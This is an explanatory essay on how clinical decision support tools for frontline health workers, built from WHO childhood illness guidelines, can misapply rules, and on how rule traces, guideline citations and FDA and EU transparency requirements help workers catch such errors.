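# Showing health workers the reason behind each automated suggestion so that they can catch misapplication

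## How automated suggestions are made and how they are misapplied

Clinical decision support software uses facts about a patient to give a health worker suggestions, such as a likely diagnosis, a drug and its dose, or a referral to hospital. It usually runs inside the electronic health record in large hospitals, but in clinics with few doctors it more often runs on a phone or tablet and takes the worker through the consultation screen by screen. Much of its advice comes from published clinical guidelines, in which bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) set out how to treat a condition.

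A suggestion is misapplied when it follows a sound guideline but is wrong for the particular patient. The health worker in the room with the patient is usually best placed to catch the mistake. Many designers and regulators hope that an explanation, meaning whatever the software shows as its reason for a suggestion, will help the health worker do so. Others doubt it and would rather put the effort into testing the software.

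Frontline workers are the people who treat patients directly. They range from primary care doctors and nurses to community health workers, who have much shorter training and often see families at home. These groups work from different documents. WHO wrote its *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) chart booklet* (2014) for doctors, nurses and other health professionals who see children under five. WHO's *Caring for the Sick Child* is for community health workers, and one version covers only the treatment of diarrhoea, confirmed malaria and fast breathing.

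### From patient data to a suggestion

Several groups have turned the childhood illness guideline into software. WHO's own version, Em Care, is an app for primary care in emergencies, with first pilots planned in Iraq and Cameroon, according to Google's *WHO puts SMART Guidelines into action in emergency settings*. WHO divides the work of building such a tool into layers, starting with the narrative guideline. Specialists use it to prepare a "digital adaptation kit", a set of human-readable tables listing the data to collect and the decisions that follow. Programmers then turn the tables into machine-readable content, and the working software is built on that content.

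The tables contain the rules, each of which is the set of coded conditions that must be met before the software makes a given suggestion. The rule for pneumonia is simple enough to follow by hand.

WHO's 2014 chart booklet tells a worker who sees a child with a cough to count the child's breaths for one minute while the child is calm. The worker also looks for chest indrawing (the lower chest wall pulling inward as the child breathes in) and listens for wheeze and for stridor, a harsh noise when the child breathes in. Fast breathing means 50 or more breaths a minute from 2 months up to 12 months of age, and 40 or more from 12 months up to 5 years. The booklet classifies a child as having "pneumonia" if the child has fast breathing or chest indrawing, but no stridor and no danger sign such as convulsions. That child gets the antibiotic amoxicillin by mouth for five days. A child with none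 of these signs has "cough or cold" and goes home with a soothing remedy and advice on when to return.

On a tablet the same steps run as follows. The worker enters the age, the cough and the breath count. The worker need not enter "fast breathing", because the software can work it out from the other facts; slides from the Child Health Task Force (2024) use this very pair, breath count and fast breathing, to illustrate the difference between entered and derived data. The software then compares the facts with its rules. In WHO's draft rule table for the app, one row amounts to this:

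*cough = true, and fast breathing = true, and wheezing = false, and classification is not "severe pneumonia or very severe disease" → classification = pneumonia → complete the treatment step*

Suppose a 10-month-old has a cough, a breathing rate of 44 breaths a minute and no other sign. The rate is below the threshold of 50 for that age, so the child has a cough or cold and needs no antibiotic. But the worker enters the age as 14 months. Although every later step works as designed, the software applies a threshold of 40, classifies 44 as fast breathing and suggests amoxicillin. The wrong age also leads to the wrong dose. The booklet gives one 250 mg tablet twice a day below 12 months and two tablets twice a day from 12 months up to 3 years, so software that doses by age will suggest 20 tablets over five days, twice the course for a 10-month-old with pneumonia.

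Because the conditions are written out, the software can show them. A rule trace is an explanation that lists the conditions met and the patient values that met them. Here it would list an age of 14 months, a breathing rate of 44 against a threshold of 40, a cough, and no wheeze. A rule trace is also a faithful explanation, meaning that it states what actually produced the suggestion.

A trained model has no written rules to show the health worker. Its developers feed a program many past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs fit those cases. For a new patient, the model typically produces a score, and a suggestion appears when the score passes a cut-off. Algorithms that check the sound of a cough for pneumonia are often trained models. WHO's *Guideline on management of pneumonia and diarrhoea in children* (2024) makes no recommendation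 on them, citing a gap in knowledge. If such a model used age, the mistyped 14 months would change the score, but nobody could point to a rule that changed 44 breaths from normal to fast. To explain the suggestion, developers usually run a further calculation that estimates which inputs mattered most, and the estimate can be wrong.

A large language model (LLM) is a trained model that generates text, and it can write both a suggestion and a reason for it. The reason may cite the right booklet and the right threshold, and it reads much like a rule trace. But the model generates the reason the same way it generates any other text, so the stated reason may not be what led to the suggestion. Designers can mix the approaches, for instance by having an LLM extract the age and breath count from a written note and pass them to a coded rule. The trace would then show accurately how the rule was applied,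 but not whether the LLM extracted the right values from the note.

### Five ways to be wrong

The mistyped age is an input error; the guideline and the code are both correct. A breath count taken while the child was crying would cause the same problem. Software can reject impossible values, and the data tables behind such tools include validation conditions for this purpose, but 14 months is an ordinary age for a child in that clinic, so a range check will not catch the mistake.

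A tool can also misapply a rule when the recorded age is correct, for example if the child is six years old. The booklet's charts stop at the fifth birthday. WHO's 2024 guideline extends to children under 10, but for ages 5 to 9 it makes no recommendation on a standard clinical assessment for pneumonia, again because of a lack of evidence. A tool that applied the threshold of 40 to this child would be using a WHO number on a patient outside the rule's scope. WHO's draft table restricts its treatment step to children from 2 months to under 60 months, which is a sensible guard but depends on the age being correct. A rule's scope also includes who gives the treatment. In WHO's *Pneumonia Quick Reference Guide* (2014), a four-year-old with fast breathing gets two tablets twice a day under the table for community health workers and three under the table for staff at health facilities. A tool loaded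 with the wrong table would get every dose for that age group wrong, even though the figures are genuine.

A suggestion can also be misapplied when the worker skips a step it depends on, such as checking for wheeze. Narrowed airways, from asthma or a viral infection, can make a child breathe fast without any bacterial pneumonia. Before classifying a wheezing child with fast breathing or chest indrawing, the booklet therefore requires the worker to try an inhaled bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways, up to three times at intervals of 15 to 20 minutes, and then count the breaths again. WHO's draft implementation guide for the app sets the conditions that call up this step, and one of them is that the worker has recorded wheezing. If the worker never listened to the chest and left wheeze at "no", the app applies the guide's table row for children who do not wheeze and suggests amoxicillin.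 The full trial can take more than half an hour, so workers in a crowded clinic have an obvious reason to skip it. The table also lets workers in clinics with no inhaler mark the trial as "not feasible or available", and the child then receives the same pneumonia classification as one who completed the trial and still breathed fast.

Sometimes the worker does everything correctly, but the software's guideline is out of date or was coded wrongly. The guideline for chest indrawing, for example, has changed. WHO's *Pneumonia Evidence Brief* (2014) recounts that under WHO's older rules, based on evidence from the 1970s and early 1980s, a child with chest indrawing had "severe pneumonia" and went to a higher-level facility for injectable penicillin. WHO's *Pneumonia Policy Brief* (2014) moved most of these children to amoxicillin at home. Software that kept the old rule would put families through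 a journey and children through injections for no benefit. The recommended zinc dose for diarrhoea changed more recently. The 2014 booklet gives 20 mg a day from the age of six months, while the 2024 guideline suggests 5 mg, though only as a conditional recommendation on low-certainty evidence. A tool still based on the booklet would suggest four times the newer dose.

Coding errors are harder to see, and WHO's draft rule table seems to contain some. Three of its rows concern wheezing children whose difficulty breathing has lasted "14 days or less". If blank cells take their value from the cell above, as the layout implies, those rows give these children the label "more than 14 days or recurrent wheeze". In the booklet, a cough lasting more than 14 days is a reason to refer the child for possible tuberculosis or asthma, so a child three days into an illness could get a label meant for chronic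 cases. The table is from an early development build (0.1.0), and a nearby row gets the duration right, so this is probably a slip that a reviewer would catch, but it could survive if nobody checks the rows one at a time.

Even careful coders have to interpret a guideline, because turning narrative text into logic requires choices. *Digitalizing Clinical Guidelines* (Beynon, Guérin and colleagues, 2023) compared four tools built from the childhood illness guideline and found that all four developers had adapted its scope, content and structure. Two tools based on the same guideline can therefore recommend different treatment for the same child.

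Finally, a suggestion can be wrong even when the inputs are accurate, the child is in scope, the steps are complete and the guideline is current, because the rule has no place for a relevant fact. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, and a child who once had a severe reaction to penicillin should not get it. The recording form in WHO's 2014 booklet has no question about drug allergy, or about choking, which would point to an object in the airway instead of an infection. The form does have a line for "other problems", so workers can ask their own questions, but the pneumonia rule does not use the mother's answers.

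A suggested antibiotic can fail to help a child without having been misapplied. The 2024 guideline pooled four trials with 7,699 children who had fast breathing only. Treatment failure by day 14 was 16 per cent lower with amoxicillin than without it. The expert panel accepted that some of these children probably gain nothing from the drug, but nobody can yet identify which ones. It therefore seems fairest to call a suggestion right if it fits the current guideline and the facts a careful worker could have found, and wrong otherwise.

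### Automation bias

People tend to follow automated suggestions, or to miss problems because the software did not flag them, which is called automation bias. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, likewise includes errors of both commission and omission in its definition.

An error of commission means acting on bad advice. The worker has the 10-month-old on her lap, perhaps with a vaccination card that gives the date of birth, but she hands over the amoxicillin because the recommendation is on the screen. An error of omission means failing to act because no prompt appeared. Another mother mentions that her son's cough began while he was eating groundnuts. No screen has a question about choking, so the worker moves on to the next item, though she would have followed this up if she had been working without the tool.

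Over-reliance is a narrower term that means accepting wrong suggestions, which researchers can count. Automation bias is one cause. A worker may also accept a wrong suggestion because they don't know the breathing thresholds, have forty patients waiting, or expect blame for going against the software. Rejecting or dismissing a suggestion is called an override, and many systems store overrides, with any reasons given, in an override log.

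### Two rates, and why accuracy is not enough

Each suggestion is right or wrong, and the worker accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Worker accepts | Worker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Good advice used | Good advice lost |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Two rates summarise the table: the share of correct suggestions that workers accept and the share of wrong suggestions that they reject. Neither rate means much alone, because a worker who accepts everything scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and a worker who rejects everything does the reverse. Rejecting correct suggestions can also harm patients, for example when a child with pneumonia goes home without an antibiotic.

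Studies often report only overall accuracy, the share of suggestions that the worker handled correctly by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one. In a hypothetical example that shows the problem with this measure, software makes 100 suggestions, 90 right and 10 wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 72 of 90 (80%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
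| Wrong suggestions rejected | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Overall accuracy | 78 of 100 (78%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

The explanations made workers more likely to accept the software's suggestions, whether right or wrong. Workers used to accept 80 per cent of right suggestions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and they now accept 90 per cent and 70 per cent. The gap has narrowed from 40 points to 20, which means they have become worse at telling good advice from bad. They catch half as many errors as before, and seven patients receive wrong care on the software's advice where four did. Accuracy still rises by six points, so the explanations would look like a success if a report gave only that figure.

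The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, *A* the rate at which workers accept right ones and *R* the rate at which they reject wrong ones, then

accuracy = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *R*

When *p* is 0.9, a one-point gain in *A* offsets a nine-point loss in *R*. As the software improves, *R* counts less towards the total, so a collapse in *R* is easier to miss.

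The mix of cases matters just as much when interpreting experiments. Researchers who want enough errors to study may make half of the suggestions wrong. With *p* at 0.5, the same two pairs of rates give a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent, which reverses the overall result even though the workers' behaviour is unchanged.

Errors of omission do not appear in the table, because there is no suggestion to accept or reject. To count them, a researcher has to include patients who need something the software does not suggest, and check whether the worker provides it anyway.

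## The case for showing the rule and the guideline

People who want clinical software to show its reasons expect health workers to catch more wrong suggestions without rejecting the right ones. A worker can look at a child, listen to the chest and question the mother, so she has facts that nobody has entered in the software. But she cannot tell that a rule does not fit the child if she has never seen the rule's conditions. They therefore want the software to display those conditions, the patient values that met them, and the guideline behind the rule.

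The software shows a suggestion only when the entered data match the coded conditions, so a worker who repeats that comparison will find nothing wrong. She can catch a misapplication only by checking the display against information outside the software: whether the entered age is the child's real age, whether the coded rule agrees with the guideline, and whether the mother has mentioned anything that the rule leaves out. A display can make one of these checks easy without helping with the others.

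### How MYCIN read its rules back

The classic example is MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s. It typed questions to a doctor about a patient with an infection, then suggested the likely organism and the drugs to treat it. Its explanations began as a tool for programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command, which printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, to help find faults in the program. The group then saw that an English version would show a doctor why the program was asking a question.

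The translation was manageable because the rules used a small vocabulary. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe a library of 60 basic functions in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each function had a template, which the program filled in with the names of tests, organisms and values. One translated rule states that if an organism is round and its gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conclusion follows when the conditions definitely hold.

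MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could do so. If a rule had an unsettled condition, the program made settling it a new goal, and applied further rules or asked the doctor a question. It stored this in a "history tree", where each node held a goal, the rules tried and the reason for any failure. The WHY command traced a question up the tree to the goal it served, and HOW traced a conclusion down to the evidence for it.

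In Scott and colleagues' worked example, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN restates the doctor's question to show how it was interpreted, then gives its goal of finding the category of the organism. Next it prints Rule 37 in two parts. The first lists the three conditions already met: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The second says that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN goes up a level and shows the rule that uses the category to identify the organism.

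The doctor then asks HOW the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites Rule 27, which gave a certainty of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the organism being unable to grow in oxygen. When the doctor asks HOW it established that the organism is gram-negative, MYCIN prints "You said so", with the number of the question. This shows her which entry to recheck, but if she misread the stain, the program cannot detect the mistake.

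Doctors could also ask MYCIN why it had not reached a conclusion. When one asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found the one rule that could have suggested it and printed the condition that failed, which was that the organism be round. UT Austin's *Explanation* describes the same method for EMYCIN, a successor program, which takes the rules that match the conclusion and reports the first condition that scores below 0.2. Such queries can help workers catch some errors of omission, where there is no suggestion to explain. The worker still has to suspect that something is missing, and a rule for it has to exist. If the mother has mentioned groundnuts and no rule covers choking, the query will turn up nothing.

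MYCIN's traces also left out the reasons behind its rules, which bears on whether showing the rule is enough. William Clancey tried to use the rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A trace would show the child's age and the limit, but not that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can see when to break the rule, because discoloured teeth are a lesser harm than death from an infection. The rules omitted such reasons because the reasons generally stay the same from one patient to the next.

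The main argument for showing the guideline as well as the rule is that a full guideline often gives the reasoning behind a threshold or a ban. A chart booklet designed for quick use may leave that reasoning out.

### What doctors asked for in 1981

MYCIN's developers believed from early on that doctors would not accept a program that could not explain itself, and they later tested this belief in a survey. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, reports how 146 doctors rated 15 possible demands on a consultation program, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

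| A consultation program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

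The table leaves out nine demands from the middle of the ranking. These doctors were willing to tolerate mistakes from a program that gave its reasons, and the argument for disclosure depends on that willingness. Ratings differed little between specialties or between academics and private doctors.

However, the sample was skewed towards doctors interested in computing. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41 per cent who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect markedly different results nationwide, although they conceded in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty. The survey covered no nurses or community health workers. More importantly, it measured what doctors wanted from a program, not whether they could catch a wrong suggestion. Teach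 and Shortliffe drew a lesson about uptake, that doctors would probably reject a system that gave dogmatic advice.

The same mixed motives appear throughout the project. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five reasons for a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Understanding and debugging help people find faults, but persuasion can make them more likely to accept good and bad suggestions alike. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger, and the MYCIN papers on explanation do not report one.

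### Building a trace today

A current tool can produce a trace in much the same way. When a rule produces a suggestion, the software saves the rule's identifier and version, along with each condition and the patient value that met it. For a derived value such as "fast breathing", it also saves the breath count, the patient's age and the threshold. A template then turns this record into sentences.

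WHO's method for coding guidelines supplies much of the information a trace needs. Under a draft requirement in WHO's *SMART Base* (2026), the analysts who write decision tables should define each table's inputs, outputs and trigger, and avoid tables with ten or more inputs. That limit would incidentally keep a trace short enough to read during a consultation. In DigitalSQR's *Decision Tables*, an unofficial draft procedure, programmers turn each table into one machine-readable unit, so a trace could identify the exact table it came from.

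A trace should also state where each value came from. SNOMED International maintains a widely used set of clinical codes, and its *Rules* describes a rule that displays guidelines for early kidney disease whenever the code for it appears in a patient's record. In one false alarm, the code was in the past history section. A trace reading "kidney disease, stage 1: yes" would look correct, but "kidney disease, stage 1: from past history" would reveal the mistake.

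Missing data needs similar care, because "no" and "nobody checked" mean different things. MYCIN distinguished the two, and some of its rules tested whether a fact was still unknown. One applied when a culture was more than two days old and the program had not yet reached a conclusion about the organism's need for oxygen. If a tablet form starts with wheeze set to "no", its trace will print "wheeze: no" for a child whose chest nobody has listened to, unless the software also records that the worker never touched the field.

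Raw traces can also include clutter. Clancey found that some of MYCIN's conditions served only to prevent silly questions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism. The program he wrote to explain the rules better began by removing such conditions.

Supplying the guideline's name and version is harder than it looks. WHO's *Authoring a DAK* tells writers of its digital adaptation kits to add no clinical content beyond the source documents, so every rule should in principle have a source. But there are often several source documents. The kit for antenatal care draws on WHO's main guideline and eight other WHO documents. The kits also aim to fit about 80 per cent of settings, and countries adapt them before use. A trace that gives only "WHO guideline" as the source could therefore identify the wrong document, or attribute to WHO a threshold that a health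 ministry changed.

WHO's machine-readable formats do not automatically link a rule to the guideline passage behind it. The model for decision logic has a compulsory "source" field, but WHO's *SMART Base* defines it as a link to the file that contains the logic. WHO's *Decision-support logic*, a page from the kit for checking one's own blood pressure in pregnancy, links to the publication for the whole kit. Neither link identifies the paragraph that supports a particular rule. Developers who want a trace to cite a page have to make sure that somebody records the page number while transcribing the rule, when the guideline is already open.

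### One suggestion in three forms

The child with the mistyped age shows what each kind of display adds. The barest version of the suggestion reads:

*Pneumonia. Give amoxicillin 250 mg, two tablets twice a day for five days.*

A second version adds a citation:

*Pneumonia. Give amoxicillin 250 mg, two tablets twice a day for five days. Source: WHO, IMCI chart booklet, 2014.*

A full rule trace might look like this:

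| Item | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | Pneumonia. Amoxicillin 250 mg, two tablets twice a day for five days |
| Age | 14 months, typed in today. Dose is for 12 months up to 3 years |
| Cough | Yes |
| Breathing rate | 44 a minute, typed in today. Fast from 40 at this age (from 50 under 12 months) |
| Exclusions | Danger signs: none. Stridor: no. Wheeze: no (form default, not changed) |
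| Inhaler trial | Not done. Required only for children who wheeze |
| Guideline | WHO, IMCI chart booklet, 2014, for children from 2 months up to 5 years. Rule table version and date of last review |

Some workers can catch the error from the suggestion alone. A nurse who knows that a child under one gets a single tablet per dose will question "two tablets". But she could have worked out the treatment without the software, and the tool exists largely for workers who could not. The trace shows every worker the wrong age, beside a threshold that would have been different if the age had been right.

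The citation helps mainly with questions about the guideline itself. A worker who knows that the booklet covers only children under five may hesitate when it is cited for a six-year-old. One who has heard of a newer edition may notice from the date that the cited one is older. The citation doesn't help workers catch the mistyped age or the unexamined chest, because the booklet is genuine and its advice is sound.

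The case of the six-year-old also shows a weakness in the trace. The software made the suggestion because the programmers did not code the upper age limit. The trace lists only coded conditions, so it cannot show that the limit is missing. The worker sees the problem only because the last line gives the guideline's age range. In this case the worker needs to see both the rule and the guideline, because the fault is a difference between them.

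Similarly, some coding errors are visible in the trace alone, such as the apparent mistake about length of illness in WHO's draft table. But a wrong yet plausible threshold would be noticeable only when shown next to the guideline's figure.

| Failure | Bare suggestion | With citation | Full rule trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input error: age mistyped | Only if the worker knows the right dose | No better | Exposed |
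| Input error: breaths miscounted | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Outside the rule's scope: child is six | Only if the worker knows the rule's limits | Exposed if she knows the booklet's age range | Exposed by the guideline's age range |
| Skipped step: nobody checked for wheeze | Only if she remembers the step | No better | Exposed if the software marks defaults |
| Guideline out of date | Only if she knows the new advice | Exposed if she knows of a newer edition | Same as citation |
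| Rule miscoded | Only if she knows the guideline | Exposed if she looks it up | Exposed if the guideline's figure is beside the rule's |
| Relevant fact left out: penicillin allergy | Only if she makes the connection | No better | No better, unless she notices that allergy is absent |

For the allergy, the only useful clue is the word "amoxicillin", which appears in all three versions. A worker who has heard about the earlier reaction and knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin does not need the trace. The trace will not tell a worker who does not know, and its long list of satisfied conditions may even make the check look complete. Designers could add a line such as "this rule does not consider drug allergy", but somebody would have to think of allergy in advance, and it would then be safer to have the software ask about it.

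No display can reveal a miscounted breathing rate or a danger sign the mother forgot to mention. If the child took 36 breaths and the worker recorded 44, the trace will show 44, just as MYCIN repeated what the doctor had typed about the stain. But the trace can show how much the result depends on the count. A count of 41 against a threshold of 40 is a good reason to count again, and a worker who sees only "fast breathing" cannot know the result was so close.

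### Learning, answering to the patient and contesting a rule

Supporters also claim that disclosure helps workers learn, even when it doesn't expose a particular error. A worker who sees the threshold beside the breathing rate for months may memorise it and then be able to spot a wrong suggestion without help. But in Clancey's experience with GUIDON, bare rules taught students little. He had more hope for explanations that tie a rule to the course of the disease. For example, his program explained a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis by stating that organisms from the throat can reach an alcoholic patient's lungs and that the body's defences are weaker. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that used similar causal links and matched the explanation to the user, which would matter for a tool that both doctors and community health workers use.

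Some frontline workers want to learn this way. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 community health workers in rural India who had tried a mock-up of an app for detecting jaundice in newborns (*If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*). The workers strongly favoured explanations and expected them to build their skills and increase patients' trust. Yet they struggled to understand the ones they saw, and mistook a display of what had influenced the prediction for a list of jaundice symptoms. The explanations were simplified versions of displays that estimate which inputs mattered to a trained model, so the finding may not apply to a rule trace written in the worker's own clinical terms.

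Another argument is that workers need to know the reason for a suggestion because they have to answer to the family for the tablets they hand over. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on a program's advice and so must understand why it is appropriate. Similarly, under US law, the FDA treats a professional's ability to review the basis of a suggestion as one test of whether software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Explaining the reason to the family can also reveal mistakes. A worker who can tell the mother "he is taking 44 breaths a minute, which is fast for a child of 14 months" gives her the chance to point out that he is only ten months old.

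The last claim is that people can contest a rule only if they can see it. In a 1973 essay that influenced the MYCIN group, Gorry, who worked on a kidney disease program at MIT, wrote that a program must identify its facts and steps for the expert "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary". A nurse whose tablet tells her to send every child with chest indrawing to hospital may feel that the advice is wrong, but "the app refers too many children" gives a developer little to work with. With a trace, she can name the rule, its version and the WHO policy that replaced it. Gorry was writing about experts who would improve the program directly, but a nurse in a rural clinic usually cannot change it, so she also needs somebody to send the complaint to.

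## What regulators require software to show

Showing the basis for a suggestion can help software developers in the United States avoid regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without the premarket review that the FDA requires of many devices. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The last is that its developer must intend it to let health care professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations when making decisions about a patient.

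The Act does not specify what the professional needs to see. The FDA gives its view in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may take another approach if a professional can still review the basis for the software's suggestions. After a public comment period, the US health secretary can end the exemption for software that would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and return it to device regulation.

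### Which software can qualify

The other three criteria exclude many tools from the exemption, however clearly they show the reasons for their suggestions. Exempt software may use ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines, but it may not analyse medical images or continuous signals. A breathing rate that a worker counts and types in would normally be acceptable, because the FDA generally treats a single vital sign taken at a visit as medical information. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough is a device.

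Exempt software must also support the professional's judgement without directing it. The FDA prefers a list of options and still holds that a specific treatment directive fails this test, which may be a problem for the pneumonia app because it names one drug and one dose. But in its 2026 guidance, the FDA added that it does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

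The FDA's previous version, from September 2022, made no such allowance and counted a risk score for a specific disease as a device output. The 2026 guidance lists some risk predictions among the functions the agency will not regulate. The explanation matters more now because more products can avoid regulation if a professional can review the basis for their output.

### What the professional should be able to review

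The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information. The first is the software's purpose, the professionals it is for and the patients it covers. For the pneumonia app, that would include the age range, which rules out a six-year-old.

Developers should also list the inputs the software needs and explain plainly how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. For example, an instruction to count breaths for a full minute while the child is calm could prevent some of the miscounts that a rule trace cannot reveal.

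The longest item is a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. It should cover the general approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning, and may include the logic. It should describe the data, so that the professional can judge whether the patients in it resemble her own, and report the results of clinical validation, including any groups in which the algorithm is untested or its performance varies widely. A coded guideline needs separate validation of the medical advice and the code, because trials of amoxicillin, for example, support the advice but cannot show that a programmer copied the age limits correctly.

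Lastly, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A wheeze field left at its default of "no" should count as missing, but the software may report that no values are missing.

Only this last item has to appear in the software's output. The purpose, the inputs and the description of the algorithm can go in the labelling, such as a user manual. A developer could therefore follow the recommendations while showing the nurse only the patient's facts during the consultation. The FDA does ask developers to identify their sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version, and to put the information most relevant to the decision first to avoid overloading users.

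Of the agency's examples, the kidney software is the closest to a guideline app. It takes a diagnosis of end-stage renal disease (kidney failure), laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record, compares them with practice guidelines, and lists treatment options. The developer names the guidelines, which describe the studies behind their recommendations. With the options, the software shows how the patient's facts match the guidelines' criteria for treatment and whether any expected input was missing from the record.

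For the 10-month-old whose age the worker entered as 14 months, the same approach would show "14 months, 44 breaths a minute" next to "fast breathing: 40 or more from 12 months up to 5 years". This is nearly a rule trace, except that the FDA describes a match to the criteria in the guideline, while a trace prints the conditions in the code, which may contain a mistake.

Two of the FDA's other examples show how much detail it expects. Both describe software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks drugs for a patient, who has cancer in one example and depression in the other. The cancer software passes because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out the studies that best match the patient. The depression software fails because it doesn't identify the full reports or point out the best-matching studies.

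A trained model that suggests follow-up after a mammogram also fails, even though its developer discloses that it learned from 100,000 cases at 10 clinical sites, because the professional cannot tell which facts the model took from the record or which variables most influenced the result. A developer could try to fix this by listing the influential variables, but such a list is usually an estimate, and the FDA does not ask developers to show that it reflects how the model reached its result. A plausible but inaccurate list might seem to meet the guidance and still mislead a nurse.

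### Urgent decisions

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reason behind a suggestion. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently, citing a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The FDA may choose not to enforce its device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but it would enforce them if the same software predicted an event within 24 hours.

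An app for childhood illness would probably combine exempt and regulated functions, which the FDA allows. A worker has time to check a suggestion of oral amoxicillin, but perhaps not a suggestion to send a convulsing child to hospital at once. However, the FDA focuses on how urgent the patient's condition is, and a nurse with forty patients waiting may also lack time to read an explanation for a mildly ill child. In its examples of exempt software, the agency assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training".

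In 2022 the FDA counted urgency against software because it directed the professional's judgement and because it left her no time for review. The 2026 guidance largely keeps only the second reason, and the correction on 29 January was made mainly to delete leftover references to the first. Some examples at the back of the document still mention both. The change makes little practical difference, since software has to meet every criterion, but it links the treatment of urgent software more clearly to whether anyone can check it.

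### Whether community health workers count

The exemption covers only software for health care professionals. The FDA counts as a professional anyone who holds a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, issued by a state, a territory or a similar authority. Its examples include physicians, several kinds of nurse, pharmacists, technologists and "any other practitioner or allied health professional". It does not mention community health workers.

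Some US states certify community health workers, and a developer could argue that certified workers qualify as health care professionals. The argument is uncertain because a certificate for outreach or health education may not count as permission to administer care. A worker with no such credential falls outside the definition, so software that advises her cannot use the exemption, and neither can software that advises patients or family caregivers. Showing every rule behind a suggestion would not make the app exempt, though the FDA might still choose not to enforce device rules against it if it is low-risk.

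The restriction is sensible because users need knowledge of their own to review a suggestion independently. The FDA expects users of the kidney software to have enough training to understand the guidelines. A worker with a few weeks' training may be able to check a child's age but not the reasoning behind a threshold. On this approach, the regulator should examine the software more closely when its users have less training. The FDA has no authority over a health ministry that adopts an app in Cameroon, but the ministry faces the same choice between relying on its workers to review the app's suggestions and checking the app itself.

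### Possible review and actual review

The statutory standard depends on what the developer intends the software to enable, so a developer can meet it without evidence that any professional has used the displayed information to reject a wrong suggestion. The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence when it writes that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to see whether their software meets the criterion. It does not specify which cases require testing, how many users to include or what result would count as a pass.

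Usability testing could mean asking twenty nurses whether the screen is clear. It could also mean giving them 100 cases, with the wrong age entered in ten, and counting how many wrong doses they reject and how many right ones they accept. Only the second test would show whether nurses can tell wrong doses from right ones, and the FDA does not require it.

### European duties

In the European Union, showing the basis of a suggestion does not exempt software from regulation. The AI Act of 2024 requires transparency for "high-risk" systems, along with other measures such as risk management and record-keeping. AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is generally the case for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

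The simplest tools may fall outside the AI Act. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, but includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. A table of breathing thresholds could well belong to the first group, while a program like MYCIN, which chained hundreds of rules together, looks more like the second. The Act may therefore not require explanations from the software that can most easily produce faithful ones, although device law can still apply to that software.

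Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using it, such as a hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and input data, and, "where applicable", information that helps to explain its output. A hospital could receive all this information without the system showing any of it to nurses.

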